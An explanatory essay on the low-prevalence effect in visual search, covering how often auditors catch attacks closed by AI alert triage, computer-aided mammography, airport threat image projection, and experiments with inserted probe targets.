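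Still, the figures roughly show how rare attacks are among alerts that people normally ignore. Intezer says a typical enterprise generates hundreds of thousands of alerts a year. If most of these are low-severity, 50 threats among them would be one or two per 10,000, close to the 0.02% in the example.

Prevalence also varied by type of alert. Only about 2% of alerts about impossible travel and odd locations were real compromises, compared with almost 9% of the endpoint alerts (alerts from individual computers) that the protection software had not handled automatically. In Layman and Roden's experiment with impossible-travel alerts, even the low-prevalence group saw attacks in 14% of alerts.

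Intezer also ran forensic scans on some computers and found active compromises behind 1.6% of the scanned alerts, even though the protection software had reported the threat as dealt with. These scans are the closest its data comes to an audit of automated decisions. The 1.6% rate is about eighty times the prevalence among closed alerts in the example, but Intezer may well have scanned the machines that looked most suspicious.

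Williams gives no escalation rate or miss rate for Intezer's own AI triage and does not mention audits of the alerts it closes. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review. Public information on how often SOCs check such closures seems scarce, although that would be the most useful figure to have.

### Rarity is a problem for the AI system too

A machine-learning system can also perform worse when attacks are rare in its data. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepCASE, which judges an alert by the alerts that preceded it on the same machine. DeepCASE clusters similar sequences of alerts, and an analyst labels each cluster after checking a sample. New alerts that fall close to a cluster get its label. Alerts that fit no cluster, or are of a type new to the system, go to a person.

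The researchers had 24.5 million alerts that a working SOC had collected from an educational institution over about five weeks. None came from a real incident, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts, or about one in 40,000. They then switched off noisy detection rules, as SOCs commonly do, to create versions of the data in which attack alerts made up a larger share, up to roughly 1%.

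DeepCASE did better on the versions in which attacks were less rare. It showed the analyst more of the attack alerts and fewer of the irrelevant ones. Switching off rules also changes things such as the amount of data and the variety of alerts, so the researchers built control datasets to separate these influences. In their regression, imbalance between attacks and benign alerts had an effect of −1.03 on a standardised scale, while the other factors had effects between −0.04 and 0.01.

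That separation isn't complete, because imbalance between types of alert was too closely related to the imbalance between attacks and benign alerts for the regression to include both. The researchers also copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data so that DeepCASE could learn what attacks look like. They warn that its scores do not indicate how it would perform in use, though the comparison between datasets should hold because they did this for every dataset.

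Rule tuning alone removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts. If it removes no attacks, this raises prevalence up to 250-fold, more than AI triage does in the example. But a switched-off rule produces no alerts to audit, whereas an attack alert that AI triage closes stays in the closed pile, where somebody could still find it.

### Which attacks end up among the closed alerts

The calculations so far treat all attacks as equally hard to recognise. The two attacks that the AI system closes each day are unlikely to be typical, because it closes the alerts it classifies as harmless. If the same features make these attacks look harmless to people, the auditor has to find attacks that are both rarer and harder to recognise than those in the original queue.

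Attackers can aim for this by using a computer's own legitimate commands. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that triage tools which rank alerts by statistics, such as how unusual an event is, handle these attacks badly because the activity looks statistically much like an administrator's. The paper makes this point to motivate a different method, so it isn't a neutral source, but the reasoning is sound.

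The 18 attacks in the escalated queue are presumably easier to spot than average, but the 200 benign alerts are the ones that looked suspicious enough for the AI system to escalate. An analyst may therefore find it harder to tell attacks from benign alerts in this queue than in the original one, which could offset some of the benefit of higher prevalence.

Tsegai and colleagues' records suggest that an AI system and an auditor could miss the same attack because the same searches returned nothing. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned nothing. One of them closed 98.6% of these alerts, compared with 30.3% of the attack alerts for which at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. An auditor who repeats the agent's searches will get the same empty results, and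 if the low-prevalence effect makes them stop early, they won't try others.

The audit finds fewer attacks if the auditor tends to miss the same ones as the AI system. If an auditor who misses 30% of attacks in general makes errors unrelated to the AI system's, they also miss 30% of the attacks in the closed pile and find one every two weeks. If the errors are correlated, they might miss 80% of those attacks and find one every 50 days. A manager who still assumed a 30% miss rate would then estimate that the AI system closes about 0.6 attacks a day, when the true number is two.

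An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret for the same reason. An auditor who misses 30% of attacks would, by chance, find none in about one month in eight, and one who misses 80% would find none in more than half of months. Few finds could mean either a good AI system or a poor auditor, which is one argument for seeding the audit sample with known attacks.

There is some evidence on whether AI systems miss the same attacks as each other, but none on whether they miss the same attacks as analysts. All five approaches in the study by Tsegai and colleagues missed the same 26 of 225 attacks. Given their miss rates, all five would have missed only about nine if their errors had been independent. Twenty of the 26 came from scanning a WordPress website, so an AI filter may close the alerts for whole types of attack. But at least one approach escalated each of the other 199 attacks, so most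 errors were not common to all, even among systems that used the same model and tools.

In radiology, AuntMinnieEurope's *Standalone mammo CAD uncovers screening misses* (2013) reports a Dutch study in which software working on its own could have detected more than 10% of the breast cancers that two human readers had missed. The software was useful because it made different errors from the readers. But if the figure was not much above 10%, the software would also have missed most of those cancers.

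Researchers can overlook errors that AI and people share if they test the AI only on targets that people have already found. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, describes a study by Lång and colleagues in its briefing *Clinical and technical evidence*. The study tested AI that removes low-risk mammograms before radiologists read them. Screening had detected all 68 cancers in the 9,581 examinations, so they do not include any that both the radiologists and the software would miss.

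### Cancers that the software fails to mark

Nobody seems to have measured how analysts' miss rates change when AI triage sorts their alerts. The nearest tested case is computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a medical image and a person decides.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained volunteers to find a cancer pasted into real mammograms. One group of 24 worked without help. Another 24 saw a red box on some images and knew that it would usually surround the cancer if there was one. For every 100 cancers, the box was in the right place for 60 and the wrong place for 20, and there was no box for the other 20.

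| | Misses, cancer in 50% of images | Misses, cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Group without software | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When cancers were rare, people using the software missed fewer of the cancers it marked, which were the majority, but more than twice as many of the unmarked ones as the group without software. Weighting marked and unmarked cancers by how often each occurred gives an overall miss rate of about 11.5% with the software, slightly worse than the 10.2% without it.

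Kunar and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people trusted the software instead of their own search. The low-prevalence effect may explain part of it. In the 2% condition, the software in effect split the 5,000 images into two groups. Cancers appeared in 6.4% of the 1,250 images with a box and 0.5% of the 3,750 without one. People who noticed this difference would have had good reason to search the unmarked images less carefully. The experiment can't separate the effect of trusting the software from the effect of accurately sensing how rare unmarked cancers were, and the two would also occur together in an alert queue.

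The result was different when people had to look for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign. With the software, people missed about 10% of the rare cancers overall, compared with 20.0% for another group without it, and rarity no longer made a detectable difference. Those using the software missed 16.3% of the rare cancers on images with no box and 24.4% where the box was in the wrong place.

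But people with the software also wrongly reported a mass on about 36% of the healthy images in the rare-cancer condition, compared with 13% without it. They seem to have become more willing to report a mass, even where the software had marked nothing. So a missing mark does not always lead to more misses, and the outcome may depend on how ambiguous the targets are. Alerts are probably closer to this second task, since attacks take many forms.

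The timing of the software's marks also affects how many cancers people miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared marks that appeared with the image against marks that appeared only after people had given a first answer, at a prevalence of 10%. Misses fell from 29% to 21% when people answered first, with no detectable rise in false alarms. The improvement came mostly from images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was in the right place, answering first raised misses from 6% to 11%, because people sometimes stuck to their first answer. When using the software was optional, people consulted it on only 34% of the images.

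Strong warnings can also help. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a more forceful warning with instructions reduced over-reliance on the software, while only telling people about its drawbacks made no difference.

An auditor of closed alerts can't easily form a first opinion without knowing the AI system's verdict, because the system closed every alert in the sample. A team could hide the verdict by mixing the audit sample into the escalated queue. In the example, analysts would then review about 707 alerts a day with a prevalence of 2.6%. They would review the closed alerts expecting to find an attack now and then, but the 18 escalated attacks would be in a queue where attacks are about a third as common as before.

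## How threat image projection works at airports

For at least two decades, airports have used threat image projection (TIP), which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images that screeners inspect and records which ones they find. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

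Airports use TIP both to measure how well screeners detect threats and to help them detect more. The evidence for using it to measure detection is much better than the evidence for using it to improve detection.

### The library and the choice of bag

A TIP system needs a library of threat images. The European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) sets out the EU's detailed aviation security rules. Its original text requires at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles when an airport uses TIP as on-the-job training. Each article must appear in a variety of orientations.

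Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport with much smaller libraries. It had one library of about 1,000 images for each of its two types of X-ray machine. Each object appeared in four images from different angles, and at least 60% of the images were of bombs. The airport said its libraries complied with EU rules, presumably because it did not rely on TIP to meet the training requirement.

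Screeners can learn to recognise images that stay in use for years, so the airport replaced at least 10% of them annually. The UK has a similar rule. Its Civil Aviation Authority announced in *Threat image projection* that from 2024 image libraries for cabin-baggage scanners that detect explosives would need approval. The owner must change 10% of a library's images to renew its approval. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* lists the approved libraries, and since April 2026 it has also covered hold baggage, according to govdiff, a site that tracks changes to government pages.

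For cabin baggage, the software projects a threat into the image of a passenger's real bag. For hold baggage, it can instead show a ready-made image of a different bag with a threat inside. Ready-made images don't work at a checkpoint, because the screener can see the passenger's bag on the belt. The EU therefore allows them only where the screener cannot see the bags, and requires a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to get the same image twice within 12 months.

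The software picks bags at random. EU rules require that operators can set the percentage of bags picked, and that the threats do not always appear in the same position. Rapiscan Systems' *Rapiscan Threat Image Projection*, a manufacturer's information sheet, lists the insertion frequency, the mix of threat types and decision time limits among the settings a supervisor can change.

Airports typically project threats into 1–4% of bags, according to Buser and colleagues, and the airport they studied aimed for 2.9%. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports one insertion per 50 cabin bags and one per 30 hold bags. Half of the pictures inserted among hold bags were harmless, so a screener there would have seen a fictional bomb about once in 60 bags.

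### Merging the threat with the bag

Objects in an X-ray image look partly transparent, and their colour and brightness depend on their material and density. Where a projected gun overlaps a shoe, the software has to calculate how the two would look together. It must also process the gun the same way as the rest of the image, for example by sharpening its edges by the same amount.

Threat image projection (TIP) is harder with computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of the bag. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A reference architecture for plausible Threat Image Projection*, describe the move to three dimensions as a significant challenge. Most TIP research used older machines that show one or two flat views.

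### The response, the message and the log

When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system shows whether it had projected one. If they don't find a projected threat within the time limit, the system records a miss.

| | Threat projected | No threat projected |
|---|---|---|
| Screener signals a threat | Message reporting a hit; screener inspects the bag again without the projected threat | Message that nothing was projected; staff search the bag or test it for explosives |
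| Screener does not signal in time | Message reporting a miss | No message; the bag goes through |

After a hit, the screener must inspect the bag again because it could still contain a real threat. EU rules forbid any sign that a projection is coming. After a hit or a miss, the system shows a message along with the threat image, so screeners can see what they missed. The message must not cover the image of the bag, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. The rules also require a message when a projection fails in a way that the screener can see.

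Screeners log in individually, so the system can keep a record for each person. Screeners at the airport in the 2025 study knew TIP was monitoring them. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and many airports also make them pass an image test before they return to the X-ray screen. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) similarly used the results to evaluate individual officers and shape its training, according to its archived page *Threat Image Projection*. TaoSecurity's *TSA Lessons for Security Analysts* (2008), a blog post that quotes a CNN report, adds that the computer congratulated screeners when they found a projected threat.

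### What the authorities publish and withhold

Many countries require airports to use TIP. In the UK, TIP for cabin baggage is a regulated provision, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, the contractor that assesses image libraries for the British authorities.

The public documents explain the procedure in some detail but leave out many of the numbers. The European Commission puts some security measures in a separate decision, which it sends to member states but does not publish. The regulation refers to such a decision for the technical standards of X-ray equipment. In the UK, a company that wants to assess TIP systems receives the detailed requirements only after passing a first check, and its staff need security clearance.

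Researchers also avoid stating the minimum hit rate. Buser and colleagues mention only "a certain threshold". Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the threshold is sensible, or how many competent screeners fall below it by chance. The rules may also have changed since 2015, because the European Commission has amended the regulation, including its provisions on staff training and certification.

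### How many threats it takes to judge one screener

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck. One person may get several bombs in plain view while another gets knives hidden behind a laptop. Psychologists call a score reliable if most of the variation between people reflects real differences in performance:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and 30% is error. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they split each person's results in half and check how closely the halves agree.

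Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' hit rates on even and odd days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months were somewhat higher, between 0.32 and 0.58. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, the even–odd correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and exceeded 0.9 with six months or more.

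The recommendation to pool plenty of data before judging an individual screener is sound, but pooling wasn't enough to make the cabin-baggage scores reliable. Seven months of cabin data were less consistent than one month of hold-baggage data. The cabin threats seem to have been too easy, since almost everyone scored near the top. The hold-baggage images were harder, and each threat always appeared in the same place in the same bag, which reduced the effect of luck on the scores.

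The 2025 study by Buser and colleagues is much larger, with about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 cabin-baggage screeners over four years. It tested whether a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability improves with more data:

*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the reliability with the original number of threats and *r*₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many. The formula fitted the data well. In the first half-year, 93 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, reaching 0.9 would take about 3.9 times as many, or roughly 360. At an insertion rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to inspect more than 12,000 bags to see that many.

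| Reliability | Threats needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw fewer | Threats needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

Textbooks on psychological testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. Airports often total the results every six months, but by the last half-year of the study, six months of data were too few to reach even 0.8 for four out of five screeners.

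The scores became less reliable because they became more alike. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and when most screeners find nearly every threat, the remaining differences between their scores are largely due to luck. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images. A typical screener saw about 1,650 projected threats during the study, from two libraries of around 250 objects each, so the same objects must have come up repeatedly. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

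Reliability concerns the ranking of screeners, but a manager with a fixed pass mark also needs to know how precise each score is. A screener who finds 80 of 100 randomly chosen threats could have a true hit rate from about 71% to 87%, so the manager could not be confident that the screener's true rate was above a pass mark of 75%.

### Whether the scores predict detection of real objects

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting projections. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with results from covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Across almost 1,200 tests, about 470 screeners found the item 79% of the time.

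Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.46 times the odds of finding the item, equivalent to going from a 79% chance to about 85%. The analysis controlled for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test. Difficulty mattered far more than the TIP score. The odds of finding an item in the hardest grade of test were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

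This is fairly good evidence that TIP measures something relevant, and it is stronger than the earlier evidence. In 2017 Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another. But "predict" may be too strong a word, because for each covert test the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results from the six months before and the six months after. The airport also discussed each test's outcome with the screeners involved, which might have affected their later TIP scores.

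The relationship also doesn't establish that high scorers have better sensitivity. A screener with a low criterion, who flags bags on weaker evidence, will find more projected and smuggled threats too, and a false alarm rate is needed to rule out that explanation.

Screeners had a higher hit rate on TIP images than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones. Covert tests also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot measure.

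### Why false alarms are hard to count

In cabin screening, TIP systems record an alarm whenever a screener signals a threat and the system has not projected one. Many of these alarms are correct because the bag contains a real knife or, much more often, a bottle over the 100 ml limit or a laptop that should have been in its own tray. A screener who is good at finding these items would look careless if a manager treated every alarm as a mistake.

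The systems that Hofer and Schwaninger studied also did not record when a cabin screener correctly cleared a bag, so the researchers had to estimate the number of ordinary bags from the average insertion rate. Individual alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19%, which suggests large differences in readiness to signal a threat, even if some screeners encountered more prohibited items.

Hofer and Schwaninger propose recording real finds separately and subtracting them from the alarms. Hold-baggage systems offer a simpler solution, because they can insert pictures of bags known to be harmless. Any alarm on one of these is a false alarm, and a manager can use the false alarm rate and the hit rate to calculate d′ and c. Two decades later, Buser and colleagues still had no usable false alarm rate for cabin screening, because the system supplied only total counts of rejected bags.

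### What makes a projected threat easy or hard

The same screener finds some projected threats much more easily than others. A gun lying flat has a familiar outline, but seen end-on it may look like a small dark block. Other objects can also overlap the threat, especially in a cluttered or dense bag.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated how much each of these matters. They showed 600 projected images from an airport's machines to 83 working screeners in a simulated task in which a quarter of the images contained a threat. At least 20 screeners judged each image.

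The threat image itself had the largest effect on how often people missed it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.50. The researchers call this variable view difficulty, but they measured it by how often screeners at the airport had missed the same image in any bag, so it includes the type of threat as well as the viewpoint. Overlap with other objects had an effect of 0.30. Bag complexity had no detectable direct effect, but complex bags produced more overlap, which gave complexity an indirect effect of 0.24.

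Because difficulty varies so much, two screeners' scores are comparable only after each has seen enough threats for chance differences in difficulty to average out. The average hit rate also depends on the mix of bags, and it was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out the simplest ones. Terrorists would presumably choose a cluttered bag over an almost empty tray, so an average over all bags overstates how well screeners would detect a real attack.

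### How screeners could learn to spot the projection

The software places threats at random and does not always produce a believable image. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger interviewed nine screeners about the flaws they noticed at work. Another 51 screeners then rated a set of 600 images, and each image received at least 12 ratings.

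Screeners judged about two thirds of the images to be realistic. They saw a technical flaw, or artefact, in 24%. In some of these, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They also judged that 26% of the images, including some with artefacts, showed something no attacker would plausibly do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse. Most of the problems involved loose items in trays. Screeners found 65% of the threats projected onto loose items unrealistic in some way, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

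These flaws matter because nearly every threat a screener sees at work is projected. Suppose projected bombs often lie at an angle that is rare in real luggage. Because the system confirms each detection with a message, the screener could learn over months to look for the odd angle instead of the bomb. The screener's hit rate on projected bombs would rise, but a real bomb packed neatly beside a laptop would be as hard to find as before, or harder if the screener had stopped looking for other signs of a bomb.

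The 2025 experiment suggests that this has not happened on a large scale. Screeners did find threats at odd angles more easily, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that screeners were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss a threat if it was badly aligned. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners who relied on alignment alone would find about a sixth of the threats, whereas those at the airport found 88%.

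That is reassuring about the flaws people can describe. But the estimate depends on the statistical model being right, because the researchers did not alter the images to add or remove flaws. The ratings would also miss subtle cues that screeners use without noticing, and few screeners have seen enough real bombs to know what a convincing one looks like.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats onto bags and fewer onto loose items. Some should still appear in trays, because screeners might otherwise learn to ignore the trays.

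Buser and colleagues cite Schwaninger's warning that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may think a bag is safe when told that nothing was projected. That message should worry them more, because a suspicious object that the software did not insert is real. Frequent covert tests help screeners keep the possibility of a real threat in mind.

### Whether TIP helps screeners find real threats

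TIP could improve detection by making threats more common, giving screeners practice at recognising them and alerting screeners to misses that would otherwise go unnoticed. QinetiQ, which sells services in this field, lists motivation and vigilance as further benefits. Even the manufacturer Rapiscan Systems warns against using TIP alone to train people to detect threats.

TIP raises the prevalence of threats to only 1–4%, which is still below the 10% at which misses had already risen in the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. It may therefore leave much of the low-prevalence effect in place. It could still be far better than no insertions, since without them a screener might never see a bomb in their career.

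The effect of the messages is harder to predict. Being told of a missed threat should make a screener more willing to signal one, but being told after an alarm that nothing was projected may discourage the next alarm. Laboratory experiments with inserted targets can test these effects more directly than airport records can.

Researchers often state the benefits of threat image projection (TIP) with more confidence than their evidence supports. Riz à Porta and colleagues write that TIP improves threat detection and cite Hofer and Schwaninger among others, but Hofer and Schwaninger measured the reliability of scores and did not compare screening with and without TIP. Buser and colleagues cite a 2009 conference paper by Cutler and Paddock for benefits beyond measurement. Buser and colleagues' own data can't confirm those benefits, because all of their screeners worked with TIP. The rise in hit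 rates over four years could equally reflect better detection or familiarity with the images.

Comparing airports that use TIP with airports that don't would require covert tests at both, because airports without TIP have no TIP scores. Researchers would need about 940 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 84%. The airport in the 2025 study supplied just under 300 usable tests a year, so two similar airports, one with TIP and one without, would need more than three years to supply enough.

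A difference between the airports might also have causes other than TIP. An airport that introduces TIP may buy newer X-ray machines at the same time, or start retraining its weakest screeners. Bags may be more cluttered at one airport than at another. Where the law requires TIP at every airport, there are no airports without it to use for comparison.

A single airport could run a fairer test. Supervisors can set the insertion rate, so the airport could randomly assign some machines or weeks to 1% and others to 4%, then compare the results of covert tests. This would test whether making threats more common helps screeners find real objects, but it would not measure the benefit of using TIP compared with not using it.

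## Whether inserted targets and other remedies reduce misses

Laboratory researchers know where every target is, so they can test whether inserting known targets helps people find the real ones. This is hard to establish from airport records. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Most had little effect, but one that used inserted targets worked, though it had a drawback.

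### Short blocks in which targets are common

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the 2007 experiment, in which participants looked for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. After 300 training images, they searched 1,000 more without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted this search with ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a weapon and participants received feedback.

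With the interruptions, people missed rare weapons at no higher a rate than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the interruptions had mainly lowered the criterion, making people more willing to report a weapon.

Adding blocks with many targets was not enough. *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search*, a conference abstract that seems to cover the same work, reports that in a first attempt people lowered their criterion when weapons were common and raised it again as soon as weapons became rare. The remedy worked when people got feedback during the blocks with many targets but not between them. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people then judge how common targets are from the only part of the task that gives them feedback. Ordinary alert review already resembles the periods without feedback, since analysts seldom learn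 whether an alert they closed was real.

The blocks added 400 images to a workload of 1,000, which few employers would accept. It is also unclear how long their effect lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it wears off within a few dozen images. But in *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people judged images of skin lesions in blocks of 80, and the prevalence and feedback in one block still affected decisions in the next.

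Two later studies used the same approach, the 2013 study with newly trained airport screeners and another with laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer in cell samples. According to Chen and Howe, sensitivity (d′) and readiness to report a target rose in both. They suggest that the blocks can restore sensitivity only in tasks where rarity has reduced it. That is plausible, but practice could also explain the rise in sensitivity.

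### Probes scattered through the search

The extra targets can come in one block or be scattered singly through the task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where they call each inserted target a probe.

In the first of the four experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays without feedback, 10% of which contained a T, and another 250 of the same kind with 50 extra displays added. For about half the students, the extra displays came in a single block halfway through, and 25 of them contained a T. For the others, all 50 contained a T and appeared at random points. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T, and if it had, a red circle marked the T.

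Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, by amounts that did not detectably differ. The single block was at a disadvantage because half of the ordinary displays came before it and it contained half as many extra targets. So the experiment doesn't establish that scattered probes work as well as a block without these disadvantages. Becker and colleagues prefer scattered probes because each takes only a moment and an employer can use the answers to track a searcher's performance over time.

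### Targets that the probes leave out

Inserted attacks will never cover every kind of real attack in an alert queue. The second experiment tested what happens to targets that the probes leave out. Its 160 participants searched for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. Half of the other letters were Ls, which resemble a T, and half were Qs, which resemble an O. The researchers added 50 probes and varied how many showed each target.

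The table shows the change in hit rate on ordinary displays for a target that appeared in a given share of the probes. The middle column is calculated from the number of displays.

| Share of probes showing the target | Its prevalence, counting probes | Change in hit rate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No probes added | 10% | (baseline) |
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | +0.25 |
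| 50% | 20% | +0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | +0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | +0.82 |

A target that never appeared in the probes gained nothing, and one that appeared in all of them gained most. (The value for 50% is probably a little too high relative to the others, because the researchers pooled the two letters there, which made the scores steadier.) Participants took longer to answer "absent" with probes (2.82 seconds, versus 2.67 without), which suggests a higher quitting threshold. A more careful search should help with any target, but the target that never appeared in the probes did not benefit.

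One reason may be that this target had become rarer. Adding fifty displays with a T reduced the share that contained an O from 10% to 7.5%, so any general benefit from searching longer had to offset that drop. Leaving a target out may therefore have a smaller effect when probes are only a tiny part of the work.

Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 paper suggests that frequent targets do not have to match the rare ones exactly. The guns and knives in their high-prevalence blocks were different examples from those in the rest of the task. They also found that people detected a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people detect a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues think varied probes might improve detection of a whole category, such as weapons, if people come to search for the category. Nobody seems to have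 tested that with probes.

It is unclear what counts as a category for a security analyst, but the traces that analysts check are probably a better guide to similarity than the name of the attack. Two attacks that steal passwords may leave similar traces in the login records. Ransomware attacks by different groups may have little in common until files start to disappear, even though they share a name.

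### Where people look

In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students who searched 24 letters at a time. Either the T or the O appeared in 80% of the probes, and the other in 20%. The hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them.

When there was no target, people looked at about the same number of letters before giving up, 16.5 without probes and 16.8 with them, but the probes changed the order in which they looked. For roughly the first dozen glances, people favoured letters that resembled the frequent probe, so someone who had seen many Ts looked at Ls before Qs. Misses in which the person never looked at the target fell from 17.8% of target displays to 12.5%. Misses in which the person looked at the target but didn't report it did not detectably change.

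Search order matters because people stopped with about 30% of the letters unseen, so they may never reach whatever they leave until last. This explains how probes can raise detection without making anyone search more, and why the gain should be mainly in detecting targets that resemble the probes.

This experiment gives weaker evidence that only those targets benefit. Hits on the less frequently probed target also rose significantly, and the difference between the two gains was not significant. Two other changes could have hidden an effect on the quitting threshold. The larger displays made response times more variable, and people who know a camera is following their eyes may search thoroughly anyway.

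Analysts reviewing alerts choose which evidence to check first and when to stop, although they have no display to scan. Inserted examples of password theft could lead them to open the login records sooner, and they might then close an alert before reaching the record that would have exposed another kind of attack. The eye-tracking result makes this a reasonable concern, although a fixed list of checks would reduce the risk.

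### Whether the feedback matters

The last experiment tested whether the probes need feedback. Eighty-one new participants did the T-or-O search, and 80% of the probes again contained one target. About half the participants got feedback on the probes, while the rest had no way to tell a probe from an ordinary display.

Averaged over the two groups, the hit rate on ordinary displays was 68.7% without probes and 74.4% with them. The hit rate for the frequently probed target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the increase for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. Feedback had no detectable effect on the overall gain. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making particular targets seem more common.

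Without feedback, a probe is just another target, so that group in effect did the same task at a higher prevalence and would be expected to improve. The result still means that feedback after each probe is not essential, at least when people find most of the probes.

Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback. People miss about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe cannot make targets seem more common unless somebody points it out. They also report that the group with feedback had a higher hit rate than the group without it (75.1% versus 68.0%). But those averages include the displays that both groups searched without any probes, so the groups may have differed from the start. Detection of the rarely probed target also seemed to improve slightly with feedback, but only a one-sided test supported this.

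Feedback on probes should make targets seem more common, because every message is about a target that was there. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues linked feedback on every trial to a more conservative criterion, but in those studies most messages confirmed that there was no target.

### Why the false alarms hardly moved

False alarms barely changed in any of the four experiments by Becker and colleagues, unlike in the 2007 experiment. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes improve sensitivity.

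The evidence for that is weak because there were so few false alarms. Suppose people find 68.7% of targets and wrongly report a target in 1% of displays without one. If they only relaxed their criterion until they found 74.4% of targets, their false alarm rate would rise to about 1.6%. Each person in the fourth experiment saw 120 ordinary displays without a target, so this shift would add fewer than one false alarm per person. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate d′ and c, and call for experiments with harder targets.

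An obvious T is also easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so directing attention to the right place can increase hits with almost no additional false alarms. Many security alerts are ambiguous even after the analyst has looked at all the evidence, so a greater readiness to report attacks would probably produce more false alarms than in the T task.

### Probes compared with a second reader

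Chen and Howe tested probes, which are images known to contain a target, on ambiguous targets and compared them with a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether it would be better to have one person read each image and use the time saved to read probes. They hoped success in the laboratory would justify a clinical trial.

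The volunteers, mostly students, looked for a faint T on a noisy background. The T appeared in 4% of images, and an L that they had to ignore appeared in another 4%. In the two-reader arrangement, the two people in each of seven pairs searched the same images separately, and another volunteer settled disagreements. In the other arrangement, one person searched each image, and inserted targets raised the prevalence to 44%, which takes about 71 inserted target images for every 100 ordinary ones. Other volunteers then checked anything the reader reported in the ordinary images.

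The participants knew about the probes and their purpose, because Chen and Howe thought no hospital could deceive its radiologists about them. The participants received feedback only on the probes.

A second experiment replaced the letters with pale discs representing tumours, which were malignant if the edge was blurred and benign if it was sharp. Readers often confused the targets with the background. Chen and Howe analysed both experiments by bootstrapping, or resampling the data many times to see how often a difference goes in the same direction. The table converts their odds into percentages.

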